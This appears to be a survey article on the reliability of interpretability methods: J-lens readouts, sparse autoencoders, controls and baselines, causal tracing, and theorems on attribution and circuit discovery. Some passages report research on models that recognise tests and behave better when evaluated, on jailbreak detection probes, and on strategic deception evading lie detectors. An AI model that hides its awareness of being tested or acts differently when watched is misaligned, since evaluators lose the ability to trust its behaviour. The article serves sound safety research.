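Anthropic also invited comments from consciousness researchers. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), they disagree about how close the parallel is. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop global workspace theory, call the J-space a landmark finding but note that it lacks the feedback loops that sustain conscious content in the brain. Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long accept that models have a privileged set of representations, but are not yet convinced that these form one connected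 system. The J-lens selects directions with large effects on the output, so the selected directions may all be influential for unrelated reasons.

The specialised attention heads are evidence of a shared mechanism because they relay J-lens directions better than several kinds of comparison directions, including the same set rotated at random. Butlin and colleagues still find this inconclusive, because the scores are averages and the heads might relay only fragments of the J-space.

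### Noisy layers and missing words

In the first third of the model, J-lens readouts are mostly noise. Either there is little to put into words at that stage, or the lens fails to find it. Gurnee and colleagues found some evidence of a real change in the model when they blended the embeddings of two countries. In early layers, the activations reflected the blend, but from around layer 38 they switched sharply to one country or the other. The researchers could measure this switch without the lens.

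Others have tried to make the lens less noisy. The R-lens, which *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* provides for eight models, uses different rules for tracing influence backwards through the network. In October, Anthropic introduced the J++ lens, which also uses these rules. In addition, it sorts activations into groups, calculates a separate table J for each group and gives little weight to groups that produce poor readouts. In Anthropic's tests, it found intermediate steps more reliably than the J-lens or the R-lens.

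A second limitation is that the J-lens can show only single tokens. "Blackmail" appears as "black" and "photosynthesis" as "phot". This may also be why the number swaps failed, if the model's representations of numbers do not match the number words. To find longer words, Gurnee and colleagues took about 12,700 words and, for each one, averaged the activations from passages that lead up to it. This "template lens" let them swap Tchaikovsky for Beethoven, which changed the model's answer about the composer's nationality from Russian to German. Like the tuned lens, however, it sometimes skips the intermediate steps and shows the answer. Even a complete vocabulary would leave out how concepts relate, since a list such as "spider, legs, eight" doesn't show that the spider has eight legs.

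A model's vocabulary also affects what researchers notice. Nanda and two junior researchers built a J-lens for the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, whose vocabulary includes many Chinese tokens. After ambiguous sentences, they found Chinese tokens meaning "what does it mean", and weakening these seemed to make it harder for the model to recognise the context. English has no single token for this idea, so researchers reading only English tokens could easily miss it.

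They also reproduced Anthropic's findings in Qwen, using only 25 texts to build the lens. But on some questions, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the unspoken step, so the evidence that the model works in two stages is weaker for those questions.

In *J-space, open models*, Elie found similar groups of layers in open models, but their behavior over time looked less like a workspace. In texts of 4,096 tokens, the effect of a nudge kept fading with distance, and it faded more slowly in early layers than in the supposed workspace. This counts against the idea that the middle layers are especially good at holding a thought. Specialists need to check the result because Elie is not an expert in the field and let an AI agent run the experiments almost autonomously.

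### The risk that describers make things up

Some methods describe activations in sentences, which can express relations that a word list leaves out. One method inserts an activation into a prompt and has the model itself describe it. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations. In a natural-language autoencoder, one model describes an activation in words, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description.

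A language model can write a plausible description of an activation even when the activation does not support it. Accurate reconstruction is not a sufficient check, because the two models in an autoencoder learn together and can develop a private code. If the first model writes "harbour" whenever the activation represents anxiety, the second can learn to reconstruct the activation accurately from that false description.

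Gurnee and colleagues tried to reduce this risk with an "oracle lens", which fixes the second model before training the describer. On faulty code, it produced the phrase "delete keys while iterating", which was the bug. But its descriptions accounted for only 31% of the variation in the activations, and the researchers only suspect that it invents less.

Comparing describers with another method is one way to estimate how far they can be trusted. Researchers ran a natural-language autoencoder on about 94,000 points in test conversations with Claude Opus 4.6, and it flagged 198 where the model seemed to suspect a test without saying so. They then scored the flagged points and a sample of the others by how prominent "fictional" and "simulation" were in the J-lens readout. A flagged point scored higher than an unflagged one about 85% of the time. This agreement supports both methods, but they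 could share errors.

The methods gave different results when a user wrote in English about drinking vodka at night and the model replied in Russian. The autoencoder's description indicated that the model represented the user as Russian even before the word "vodka". The J-lens showed nothing specifically Russian at those points. Either the J-lens missed something or the description was wrong, but the comparison could not show which, because it used the autoencoder's findings as the correct answers.

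A better test uses a model whose hidden behaviour is already known. A reader's comment on Nanda's review describes such a test with a model that silently followed hints. Once the commenter removed the model's chain of thought, the describers trained for it gave the same answer every time, so their output no longer depended on the activations. The J-lens kept some of its signal, but it scored 0.746 at detecting the behaviour, compared with 0.690 for a method that only counts words, and the difference was smaller than the margin the commenter had set in advance. These are one person's informal results on a single model.

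## Testing interpretability methods against controls and simple baselines

Word counting served as a baseline in that test, meaning a simple method that a more elaborate one should beat. If the elaborate method does no better, the comparison gives no evidence that it finds anything extra. Researchers can also run a control, similar to a placebo in a medical trial, by applying a method to a system where they know there is nothing to find. If the method produces an equally convincing explanation there, its explanations of other systems deserve little trust.

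### A microprocessor and a dead salmon

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Jonas and Kording applied the methods of neuroscience to a system that engineers fully understand, a computer chip from the 1970s. They simulated the chip running three video games, removed one transistor at a time and checked which games still started. Some transistors were necessary for only one game. Each of these transistors only does a small, general job, such as part of an addition, but a neuroscientist who saw the same result in a brain might conclude that some of them specialise in *Donkey Kong*. Ablation in AI models can mislead in the same way, because it shows that a component matters for a behaviour but not what the component does.

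A method can also produce a positive result when there is nothing to find. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis at the time found places in the salmon's brain whose signals seemed to predict the emotional content of the photographs. A scan measures so many places at once that some will match by chance, and the analysis did not correct for this.

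*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem. An early example involves saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influenced a classifier. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained classifier's weights with random numbers. The classifier could no longer recognise anything, yet some methods still outlined the object almost as before. Other methods passed the test because their maps changed with the weights.

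The salmon paper proposes a general version of this test. Researchers apply their method to the trained model and to many copies with random weights, then calculate:

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random copies)

With 100 copies, p is 1/101, or about 0.01, if none matches the trained model. If 20 do, p is 21/101, or about 0.21, which is too high to rule out chance.

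The paper reports three such tests of probes. In the first, probes classified film reviews as positive or negative using the activations of BERT, a language model from 2018. At every layer they did much better than guessing, but never significantly better than probes on the random copies. A random network still passes on information about which words a review contains, and that is often enough to classify it. When the task was to identify parts of speech, only probes on BERT's middle layers beat those on the random copies.

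The third test was whether a small language model represents geography. The probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the model's activations for their names. Probes on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation. Passing the embeddings through random layers reduced this to about 38%, while probes on the trained model's final layers did clearly better than those on random layers. The trained layers therefore add something, but comparing them only with guessing would also credit them with what the embeddings already contained.

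### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran the same kind of control on sparse autoencoders. They compared each trained Pythia model, ranging from 70 million to 7 billion weights, with versions whose weights were random. A language model wrote a description of each feature from texts that activated it. They then gave it texts with certain words marked, and it used the description to predict whether those words activated the feature.

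For the largest model, the descriptions scored about as well with random weights as with trained ones. Scores fell almost to chance only when the researchers replaced the embeddings with noise that changed every time a word appeared. The scores therefore measure something real, but not necessarily something the model learned. In a random network, a word with a fixed embedding still produces a recognisable pattern in the activations. An autoencoder can find that pattern, and a description such as "the word *serendipitous*" will be correct.

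A different measure did separate trained networks from random ones. In trained models, features responded to a growing variety of tokens in later layers, as expected of abstract concepts. In random models, most features kept responding to only one or a few tokens. The random versions of the smallest models also had noticeably lower description scores than the trained versions. Heap and colleagues therefore claim only that a high average score is not enough to show that autoencoders find something in trained models.

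In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first tested autoencoders on artificial data whose true features they knew. They generated activations with 100 dimensions from 3,200 features, about 20 of which were active at a time, and then trained four types of autoencoder with the correct number of features and the correct sparsity.

When all features were equally common, the TopK type recovered 99.9% of them. Another type, BatchTopK, recovered only 3 of the 3,200, although its reconstruction accounted for about 67% of the variation. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, TopK recovered 43% and the other three types recovered 7 to 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. The reconstructions from all four types accounted for 71% of the variation, so a researcher looking only at reconstruction could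 not have told the types apart. Rare features matter for safety because a model may rarely have occasion to deceive anyone.

The team then turned to a real model, Gemma-2-2B, and made parts of the autoencoder random. In one version, each feature's direction stayed at its random starting value. In a looser version, the direction could move, but its cosine similarity to the starting value had to stay at 0.8 or more. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

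The looser version did nearly as well as a fully trained autoencoder. Its descriptions scored 0.88, compared with 0.90, and its reconstruction scored 0.79, compared with 0.85. It was also at least as good for editing facts, such as changing the model's answer for where Paris is to Japan while keeping its answer that Parisians speak French.

But a feature can stay near its random starting value and still learn a good deal. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting value can also have a similarity of 0.6 to another direction perpendicular to that value, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In a space with 2,304 dimensions, almost every direction is nearly perpendicular to a random one, so each feature could reach a similarity of about 0.6 to almost any direction while staying this close to its start.

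The version with fixed directions is a cleaner control, and it did clearly worse on two tests. Reconstruction fell to 0.58, and the editing score fell from about 0.73 to about 0.6. But it matched the fully trained autoencoder at detecting concepts from a single feature, where both had an accuracy of 0.70. With 73,728 features to choose from, some will fit a concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not a judgment of the method itself.

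### How many features survive a change of seed

Training an autoencoder starts from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. If autoencoders discovered the features a model really uses, two trained on the same data with different seeds should find the same features.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, paired each feature in one autoencoder with its best counterpart in another. They counted a feature as shared if the pattern it detects and the pattern it writes both had a similarity of at least 0.7 to its counterpart's. By this measure, 42% of features were shared between autoencoders with about 33,000 features trained on a small Pythia model, and 30% between autoencoders with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B. When they trained nine autoencoders on the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in any one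 appeared in none of the other eight.

Many of the unshared features still had good descriptions. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its counterpart responded to fragments inside longer words. An autoencoder can therefore miss a meaningful feature that another run would have found. Longer training increased the overlap, larger dictionaries reduced it, and older autoencoders that use a sparsity penalty were more stable than TopK ones. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up the activations rather than a complete list of what the model uses.

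The instability looks less serious in a larger study. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, and the average feature reappeared in about 75% of the others. The rate was higher partly because they used smaller dictionaries and compared features only by the patterns they write. Most features reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none.

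Removing the stable features also damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Descriptions of unstable features mentioned parts of words 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable features.

Unstable features from different runs lay in largely the same region of the activation space but divided it up differently, so they were not pure noise. Similarly, two people can describe the same map, one using north and east and the other using northeast and northwest. A single unstable feature is therefore a poor candidate for a real unit of the model, even though the region is real. Someone who wants to base a safety claim on one feature can check whether it reappears under other seeds.

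### Steering and detecting concepts

Controls test whether an interpretability method finds anything the model learned in training, and baselines test whether the method is useful. Sparse autoencoders have mostly performed worse than simple alternatives when researchers knew in advance which concept they were targeting.

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared methods for detecting a concept in a text and for steering a model towards it. They used two Gemma 2 models and 500 concepts per test, which they took from the labels of existing autoencoder features. The detection test included difficult cases in which a word appeared in a different sense. For steering, an AI judge rated each response from 0 to 2 on three points: whether it included the concept, whether it followed the user's instruction and whether it was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

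score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, but a single zero makes the overall score zero. A model that answers every question with "Golden Gate Bridge" therefore gets no credit for including the concept.

Asking the model to include the concept worked best for steering, followed by finetuning (training the model further on examples). For detection, one of the best methods was the difference in means. It takes the average activation on texts with the concept, subtracts the average on texts without it, and uses the result as the concept's direction. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive on either task.

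Part of the problem was how the researchers chose the features. In *Steering LLMs?*, a partial rebuttal, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used supervision to select and label features, and autoencoders then steered almost as well as LoRA, a form of finetuning that trains relatively few parameters. The autoencoders evidently contained better features for steering than the original labels suggested. But autoencoders are attractive mainly because they find concepts without anyone specifying them in advance, and supervised selection gives up some of that advantage.

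*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested autoencoders in conditions where they might help with detection, such as scarce training data or wrong labels. On average, probes on autoencoder features did worse than ordinary probes in every condition. They sometimes did better on individual datasets, but adding them to a collection of ordinary methods brought no consistent gain. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* describes how promising results repeatedly disappeared once the researchers found a stronger baseline. The researchers had wanted autoencoders to do better, which makes the negative result more credible.

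Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar result in March 2025. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues wanted to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including requests that used a jailbreak (text designed to get around a model's safety rules). They expected probes on autoencoder features to do better on unfamiliar requests. An ordinary probe uses every activation and may pick up accidental patterns in its training data, which should be less likely with a probe that uses only a few meaningful features.

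The training set had about 4,000 requests and the final test set 3,850, drawn from different sources and with different jailbreaks. Some harmless requests looked harmful, for example because they asked the model to repeat a dangerous request in capital letters. The results went against the autoencoders:

- Ordinary probes were nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar requests.
- A single autoencoder feature could not even fit the training data.
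- About 20 features together did well on familiar requests but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones.
- Further training of the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

An ordinary probe also did worse on the autoencoder's reconstruction than on the original activations, so the reconstruction had lost information about harmful intent.

The autoencoders did help in one way, by revealing that harmful and harmless requests in the training data differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. Smith and colleagues corrected this before the comparison, which may have helped the ordinary probes. But they think they could have found the problem without autoencoders, given more time.

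### Searching for unknown concepts

Defenders of autoencoders reply that these comparisons test the wrong use. A probe needs examples of a known concept, while researchers can use an autoencoder to find concepts that nobody had thought of. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, calls autoencoders "actually pretty great" for generating unexpected hypotheses, but says that they do worse than simpler methods when the concept is already known.

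Autoencoders have led to some good examples of such discoveries, including features that indicate whether a model knows facts about a person or thing. These examples don't show that autoencoders lead to discoveries more often than a simpler search would. Kantamneni and colleagues also used autoencoders to find accidental patterns and poor-quality data, a task closer to discovery, and got similar results with simple methods.

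*Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments* describes a more direct test, in which an AI agent had to work out the causes of a model's behaviour, either from the transcript alone or with the help of one of three interpretability tools, including sparse autoencoders. The agent did no better with any of the tools than with the transcript alone. This held for both models studied and for all three model families used as the agent.

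The agent did use the tools. In one case, a natural-language autoencoder described the model as probably generating a random integer between a minimum and a maximum, which helped the agent see that misleading parameter names had caused an error. But in other cases the tools missed what mattered, and this cancelled out such gains. The result counts against the defenders' reply for behaviour whose causes are visible in the transcript. A tool that reads activations should help most when the transcript omits the cause.

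### Where a fact is stored and where to edit it

Interventions can also suggest practical conclusions that turn out to be wrong, such as where to edit a model to change a fact. Researchers use causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to look for where a model stores a fact. They add noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle" until the model no longer says the tower is in Seattle, then restore the original activations in one place at a time. If restoring a certain layer brings back "Seattle", that layer seems to contain the fact, and so to be the best place to edit it.

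Hase and colleagues (2023) tested whether locating a fact in a model shows where to edit it, in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* They traced facts in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, then edited the same facts in different layers. The tracing results were almost no help in predicting which layers could be edited successfully. Some layers were better for editing than others, whatever the fact. Even in the most favourable of several variants of the task, tracing improved the prediction only slightly.

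Tracing may still correctly identify where restoring information brings back an answer. Editing, however, requires a place where new information can override the old. All later layers read from the residual stream, so an edit can work even if the model stores the original fact somewhere else.

Later work found that localisation can help if it identifies the right mechanism. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo and colleagues (2024) edited only the components that look up facts, instead of those selected by tracing the output. These edits held up better when the researchers asked about the fact in a different format, and were harder to undo by retraining.

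However, a successful edit is weak evidence for localisation. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025), Wang and Veitch chose places in a model at random and searched for the best edit at each. These edits could change the model's behaviour as effectively as retraining the whole model. Someone who had tested only the supposedly correct place would have taken a successful edit there as confirmation.

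### DeepMind's pragmatic programme

After the harmful-intent test, the DeepMind team lowered the priority of autoencoder research. Smith and colleagues say their own result would not have been enough for this decision, but other groups had found similar weaknesses in steering, probing and making models forget information. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* extended the change to all the team's work.

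The team spent much of 2024 making autoencoders reconstruct activations more accurately with fewer active features. It could measure its progress but could not tell what a given improvement was useful for. The new programme therefore requires a proxy task, a measurable task on today's models that stands in for a long-term safety goal. Researchers start with the simplest methods, such as prompts, probes or reading the chain of thought, and develop more complex ones only when these fail.

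The team's main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which often recognised when it was being tested and showed no misaligned behaviour in the tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with recognising tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to about 8%. They did not need to know how the model recognises a test to do this. The most effective direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and autoencoders did not improve on it.

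The programme gives up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal, and with it the hope of certifying that a model contains no deception. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for a podcast, reports that Nanda considers the most ambitious version of the field "probably dead". DeepMind's team cites persistent reconstruction errors, models' ability to compensate for ablations, and the growing complexity of AI agents. The team wants to judge ambitious work by its results on tasks rather than dismiss it as useless.

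This standard has its own risks. The team warns that a lie detector could do well on a benchmark by catching only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", and still miss strategic deception. According to *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a critical forum post, comparisons with black-box baselines favour whatever improves a score, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model better.

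Another critic, in a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, argues that the most important breakthroughs rarely come with a plan for how people will use them. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the consequences of their theories before developing them. The programme allows curiosity-driven research, but the team aims to look for an objective test of the findings after about two weeks and to move on if it cannot find one. Two weeks may be enough to investigate one strange behaviour, but it is very little time to develop a new method such as parameter decomposition, which needed several versions before it worked on even a small language model.

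## What has been proved about the limits of explanation

A mathematical proof can cover every method or network of a certain kind, including ones nobody has built yet, whereas controls and baselines test particular methods on particular models. But every proof depends on assumptions, and most negative results about interpretability concern the worst case, which may be rare in practice.

### Shapley values

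Many attribution methods, which score the parts of an input by their influence on the output, use the Shapley value. Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 as a fair way to divide a group's earnings among its members.

Suppose A earns 10 alone, B earns nothing alone, and the two earn 30 together. If v stands for what a group earns, then

v(none) = 0, v(A) = 10, v(B) = 0, v(A, B) = 30

How much each person adds depends on who joins first. The Shapley value is the average over all possible orders:

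| Order | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A joins first | 10 | 20 |
| B joins first | 30 | 0 |
| **Average** | **20** | **10** |

A therefore gets 20 and B gets 10, which together make up the 30 they earned. For a group of any size, the formula is

value of i = average over all orders of [v(members before i, plus i) − v(members before i)]

In SHAP, the best-known attribution method of this kind, the members are the parts of a model's input, such as an applicant's income and age. To calculate v for a group of inputs, SHAP keeps those inputs at their actual values, replaces the others with values from a baseline such as the training data, and averages the model's output.

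### When attributions are no better than guessing

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that using a positive attribution to conclude that increasing the input would raise the output, as people often do, can be no better than guessing. The theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear, including the common methods SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the output is a sum of functions of one input each, each input's attribution depends only on that input's function.

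The result also assumes that the baseline includes values outside the range of changes the user is asking about, and that the models can behave quite differently outside that range than inside it. Neural networks of moderate size are flexible enough to do this.

An invented example shows why the theorem holds. A bank's model looks only at income and gives each applicant a rating between 0 and 1. The applicant earns $50,000, while half the people in the baseline earn $20,000 and half earn $80,000. With a single input, completeness determines the attribution, which is the applicant's rating minus the baseline average. Here are three possible models:

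| Model | Rating at $20,000 | Rating at $50,000 | Rating at $80,000 | Effect of a small raise | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | Rating rises | +0.2 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | Rating falls | +0.2 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 | Rating rises | −0.3 |

Models 1 and 2 have the same attribution, but a small raise would help the applicant under Model 1 and hurt under Model 2. A small raise would also help under Model 3, yet its attribution has the opposite sign from Model 1's. The attribution depends on how the model rates people with very different incomes, which is irrelevant to the applicant's question.

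The theorem generalises this example. For any two ways of responding to a small change, there are models that respond in these two ways and have the same attribution. Someone who sees only the attribution cannot tell them apart, so for any rule this person might use,

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Here, specificity is the chance of recognising a model with the first behaviour, and sensitivity is the chance of recognising one with the second. Each is calculated for the model where that chance is lowest. A coin toss gives 0.5 for each, so the sum is also 1.

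The theorem concerns the least favourable models, so attributions could still work well on most models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also studied how attributions perform on average. In a very simple family of curves with one random coefficient, the sign of the attribution was wrong for between a quarter and half of the models. They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and tested whether attributions predicted the effect of changing one input by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to chance at predicting whether an increase would raise the output. On tabular data, simpler methods such as the gradient, which measures the effect of a tiny change, could do better. On images, every method was about as good as guessing.

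The theorem doesn't apply to linear models, and the gradient is reliable for small enough changes. A direct way to find out whether a higher income would help the applicant is to enter one and run the model again. Shapley values correctly divide up the gap between this output and the average one, but it is a mistake to use them to infer how changing an input would affect the output. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the measured survival benefit.

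### Several explanations for one network

A related problem is that several different explanations of a model's internals can pass the same tests. Méloux and colleagues showed in 2025 that several algorithms can match one network equally well, and that one algorithm can match different parts of the same network (cited in Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025, *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*). The networks were tiny and computed simple logical functions, so the researchers could list every candidate explanation. The list also included several circuits that reproduced the whole network's behaviour, and several interpretations of the same circuit.

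A made-up network with two neurons shows how this can happen. Its inputs, a and b, are each 0 or 1, and it should answer "yes" if exactly one of them is 1:

neuron 1 = a + b

neuron 2 = a + b − 1, or 0 if this is negative

score = neuron 1 − 2 × neuron 2

The network answers "yes" if the score is above 0.5. One explanation is that neuron 1 detects whether at least one input is on, neuron 2 detects whether both are, and the network answers "yes" if only the first is true. Another is that neuron 1 counts the inputs that are on, and the network subtracts 2 from the count if both are. A researcher could try to decide between them by copying one neuron's activation from a run with different inputs. This can produce six combinations of activations, and both explanations predict the network's answer for all six.

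The two explanations do make different predictions about the activations. Neuron 1 has a value of 1 when one input is on and 2 when both are, which only the counting explanation predicts. More tests can therefore rule out some explanations, even if they don't always leave just one. Someone who only wants to predict or control the network's answers can use either explanation here. The choice matters more to someone who wants to know which concepts the network represents.

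### Matching any network to any algorithm

Sutter and colleagues proved a more general result about causal abstraction, a popular definition of what it means for a network to implement an algorithm. Under this definition, interventions on the network must have the same effects as the corresponding interventions on the algorithm.

The task was the one researchers had used to find the GPT-2 circuit for names. The proposed algorithm stores whether the first or second name is repeated, then answers with the other name. In "Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the second name is repeated, so the answer is "Mary". If a researcher replaces this stored information with that from a sentence that repeats the first name, the algorithm answers "John". The network passes the test if swapping the matching part of its activations changes its answer in the same way.

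To find that part, the researcher needs a mapping that translates the activations into the algorithm's variables and back. Most researchers use linear mappings, which only multiply activations by fixed numbers and add up the results. But the definition allows any mapping, however complicated. Sutter and colleagues proved that with this freedom, any network matches any algorithm for its task, under five assumptions:

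- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
- Every layer's activations are different for every input.
- At every layer, some pattern of activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network gives the right answers.

The proof works because such a mapping can compute the algorithm itself. It can identify the input from the activations and calculate the algorithm's variables. If the researcher then changes a variable, the mapping can produce activations that make the network give the required answer. Similarly, a code book that contained the text of *Hamlet* could turn a phone directory into the play.

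Sutter and colleagues found in experiments that matching succeeded even on networks that could not do the task. They trained mappings on Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million weights. The largest model started to learn the names task after about 3,000 training steps, but with a complex mapping, it matched the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage, including before any training. If the mapping can be this complex, a perfect match is therefore no evidence that a network uses an algorithm.

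The theorem shows that a suitable mapping exists, but not that a researcher can find it. In a different task, one algorithm matched a network only about half the time, whichever kind of mapping the researchers used. They attribute this to the mappings being too small. More importantly, a complex mapping that worked for the names task failed when the test sentences contained names that were not in its training data.

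### Which mappings to allow

The natural response is to allow only simple mappings. When Sutter and colleagues used linear mappings on the largest Pythia model, the match tracked the model's performance much more closely and became nearly perfect only once the model was fully trained.

One justification for this restriction is that a transformer layer can directly read a variable that has its own direction. If decoding a variable takes a large additional network, the next layer probably can't use it in that form. However, language models appear to represent some variables with more than one direction, such as numbers on a helix and days of the week on a circle, so a rule that allowed only single directions would miss part of what they use. A linear mapping can cover several directions at once, which helps with these cases but doesn't settle how much complexity to allow.

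Another justification for using simple mappings is that they have less room to memorise answers. Researchers can also test for memorisation directly, by checking whether a mapping works on new names and fails on a network with random weights. Some cases remain unclear. Sutter and colleagues found that even a linear mapping sometimes matched the algorithm more often than the model answered correctly, so the mapping may have learned part of the task. They know of no principled way to balance accuracy against complexity and recommend deciding case by case.

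### The cost of finding a circuit

Even when a good explanation exists, finding it may take too long. A network with 50 neurons contains about 1.1 quadrillion (2⁵⁰) different sets of neurons. Testing them all at a million per second would take about 36 years, and with 60 neurons it would take more than 36,000.

*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) proves that finding a circuit below a given size in an MLP is NP-hard, even for a single input. The paper counts a set of neurons as a circuit if it gives the same output as the full network on its own. No known algorithm, even one that avoids testing every set, can solve every case of an NP-hard problem without the required time growing explosively with the problem's size, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

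Finding the smallest circuit in a network is NP-hard. Proofs of this translate a problem already known to be hard into a network, so that a fast method for finding the circuit would also solve that problem. The task remains hard even if the network has few layers, if the circuit only has to be nearly as small as possible, or if a small chance of error is allowed. Requiring the circuit to work on every possible input makes it even harder. Finding a small set of neurons whose removal changes the output is also NP-hard.

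But a slightly weaker goal is easy to reach. Suppose a researcher removes neurons one at a time until the output changes. The neurons present just before the last removal form a circuit, and the last neuron removed is one that the circuit needs. In a network of 50 neurons, this takes at most 50 removals. Other neurons in the circuit may be unnecessary, and the circuit may fail on other inputs. Adolfi and colleagues point out that a common automated method also removes components one at a time, and that this may explain why its circuits are often useful but seldom minimal. It is also easy to find neurons that respond to every example in one group of inputs and to none in another, because each neuron can be checked separately.

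NP-hardness applies to the hardest networks, and trained ones may be easier. Computer scientists already have programs that solve many practical cases of NP-hard problems, and Adolfi and colleagues show how to translate the search for a circuit on a single input into a form these programs accept. There is also a precedent in learning theory. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) observe that neural networks learn and generalise better than classical theory could guarantee. They prefer theories that accurately predict the average case to ones that prove bounds for the worst case. But the theory they expect would describe overall statistics of training and of the resulting networks rather than individual circuits.

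Nobody has yet identified a property of trained networks that makes finding minimal circuits easy. Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence is against one, since existing methods often produce circuits that are unfaithful or larger than necessary. Those failures could also come from poor methods, so they are weak evidence about what is possible. Researchers are still looking for automated methods with provable guarantees, which are the subject of *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026). Cryptographic results show that no practical inspection of a network can reveal certain kinds of hidden behaviour.

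### Shorter proofs through better explanations

Knowing how a model works may also let researchers prove something about its accuracy with far fewer calculations than running it on every possible input. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this by training small transformers, with one attention head and no MLP, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Running one of these models on all 16.8 million possible inputs proves exactly how accurate it is, but the number of inputs grows too fast for this to work on larger models.

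The mechanism is simple. The attention head attends mostly to the largest number and copies it to the output. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4, and the order of the numbers hardly matters. The researchers used this knowledge to write 102 different proof strategies, including these three:

| Proof strategy | Approximate number of operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
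|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Analyze attention and copying separately | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the full explanation of both | 2 million | 70.2% |

The figures are averages over 151 models. The second strategy only has to consider inputs with at most three different numbers (the largest, the last and one other) and assumes the worst about their order. The third is about 16 times shorter but guarantees much less. The models' accuracy doesn't depend on the strategy, so the lower percentages reflect what each proof leaves unexplained.

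An ordinary ablation might set the unexplained parts of a model to their average, but in a proof, researchers have to assume that those parts do as much damage as possible. Suppose a model has 100 small unexplained errors, each either +0.1 or −0.1. If their signs are random, the errors mostly cancel and typically add up to about 1. But unless researchers can prove that the errors cancel, they have to allow for a total of 10. Gross and colleagues consider the accumulation of such errors the main obstacle to short proofs, and it gets worse as a model gains components.

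*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes compact proofs as a way to grade any explanation by both accuracy and simplicity. An incorrect explanation leads to a weak guarantee, and one that merely lists the model's behaviour leads to a long proof. Wu and colleagues used this method to find the gaps in earlier accounts of the networks that combine shuffles.

Proving such results for large language models would be much harder. They have many layers, so errors can accumulate more, and they also have MLPs. A precise claim about their accuracy would require specifying the correct continuation of every text and exactly how likely each text is to occur, and nobody can do either. A narrower property might be easier to define, but errors would still accumulate.

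### Predicting behaviour from weights alone

The Alignment Research Center tries to estimate a network's average behaviour from its weights, without running the network. It seeks estimates rather than proven guarantees because it wants to avoid assuming the worst about everything unexplained. The usual alternative is sampling, which means running the network on random inputs and averaging the outputs. The organisation's research builds on a conjecture called the matching sampling principle. According to *Low probability estimation*, an algorithm that uses the network's structure should be able to match or beat any estimate made by sampling.

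A neuron's average activation can sometimes be calculated without testing it on sample inputs. If the input follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the neuron turns negative values into zero, its average activation is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. Estimating this from 10,000 random inputs would typically give an error of about 0.006.

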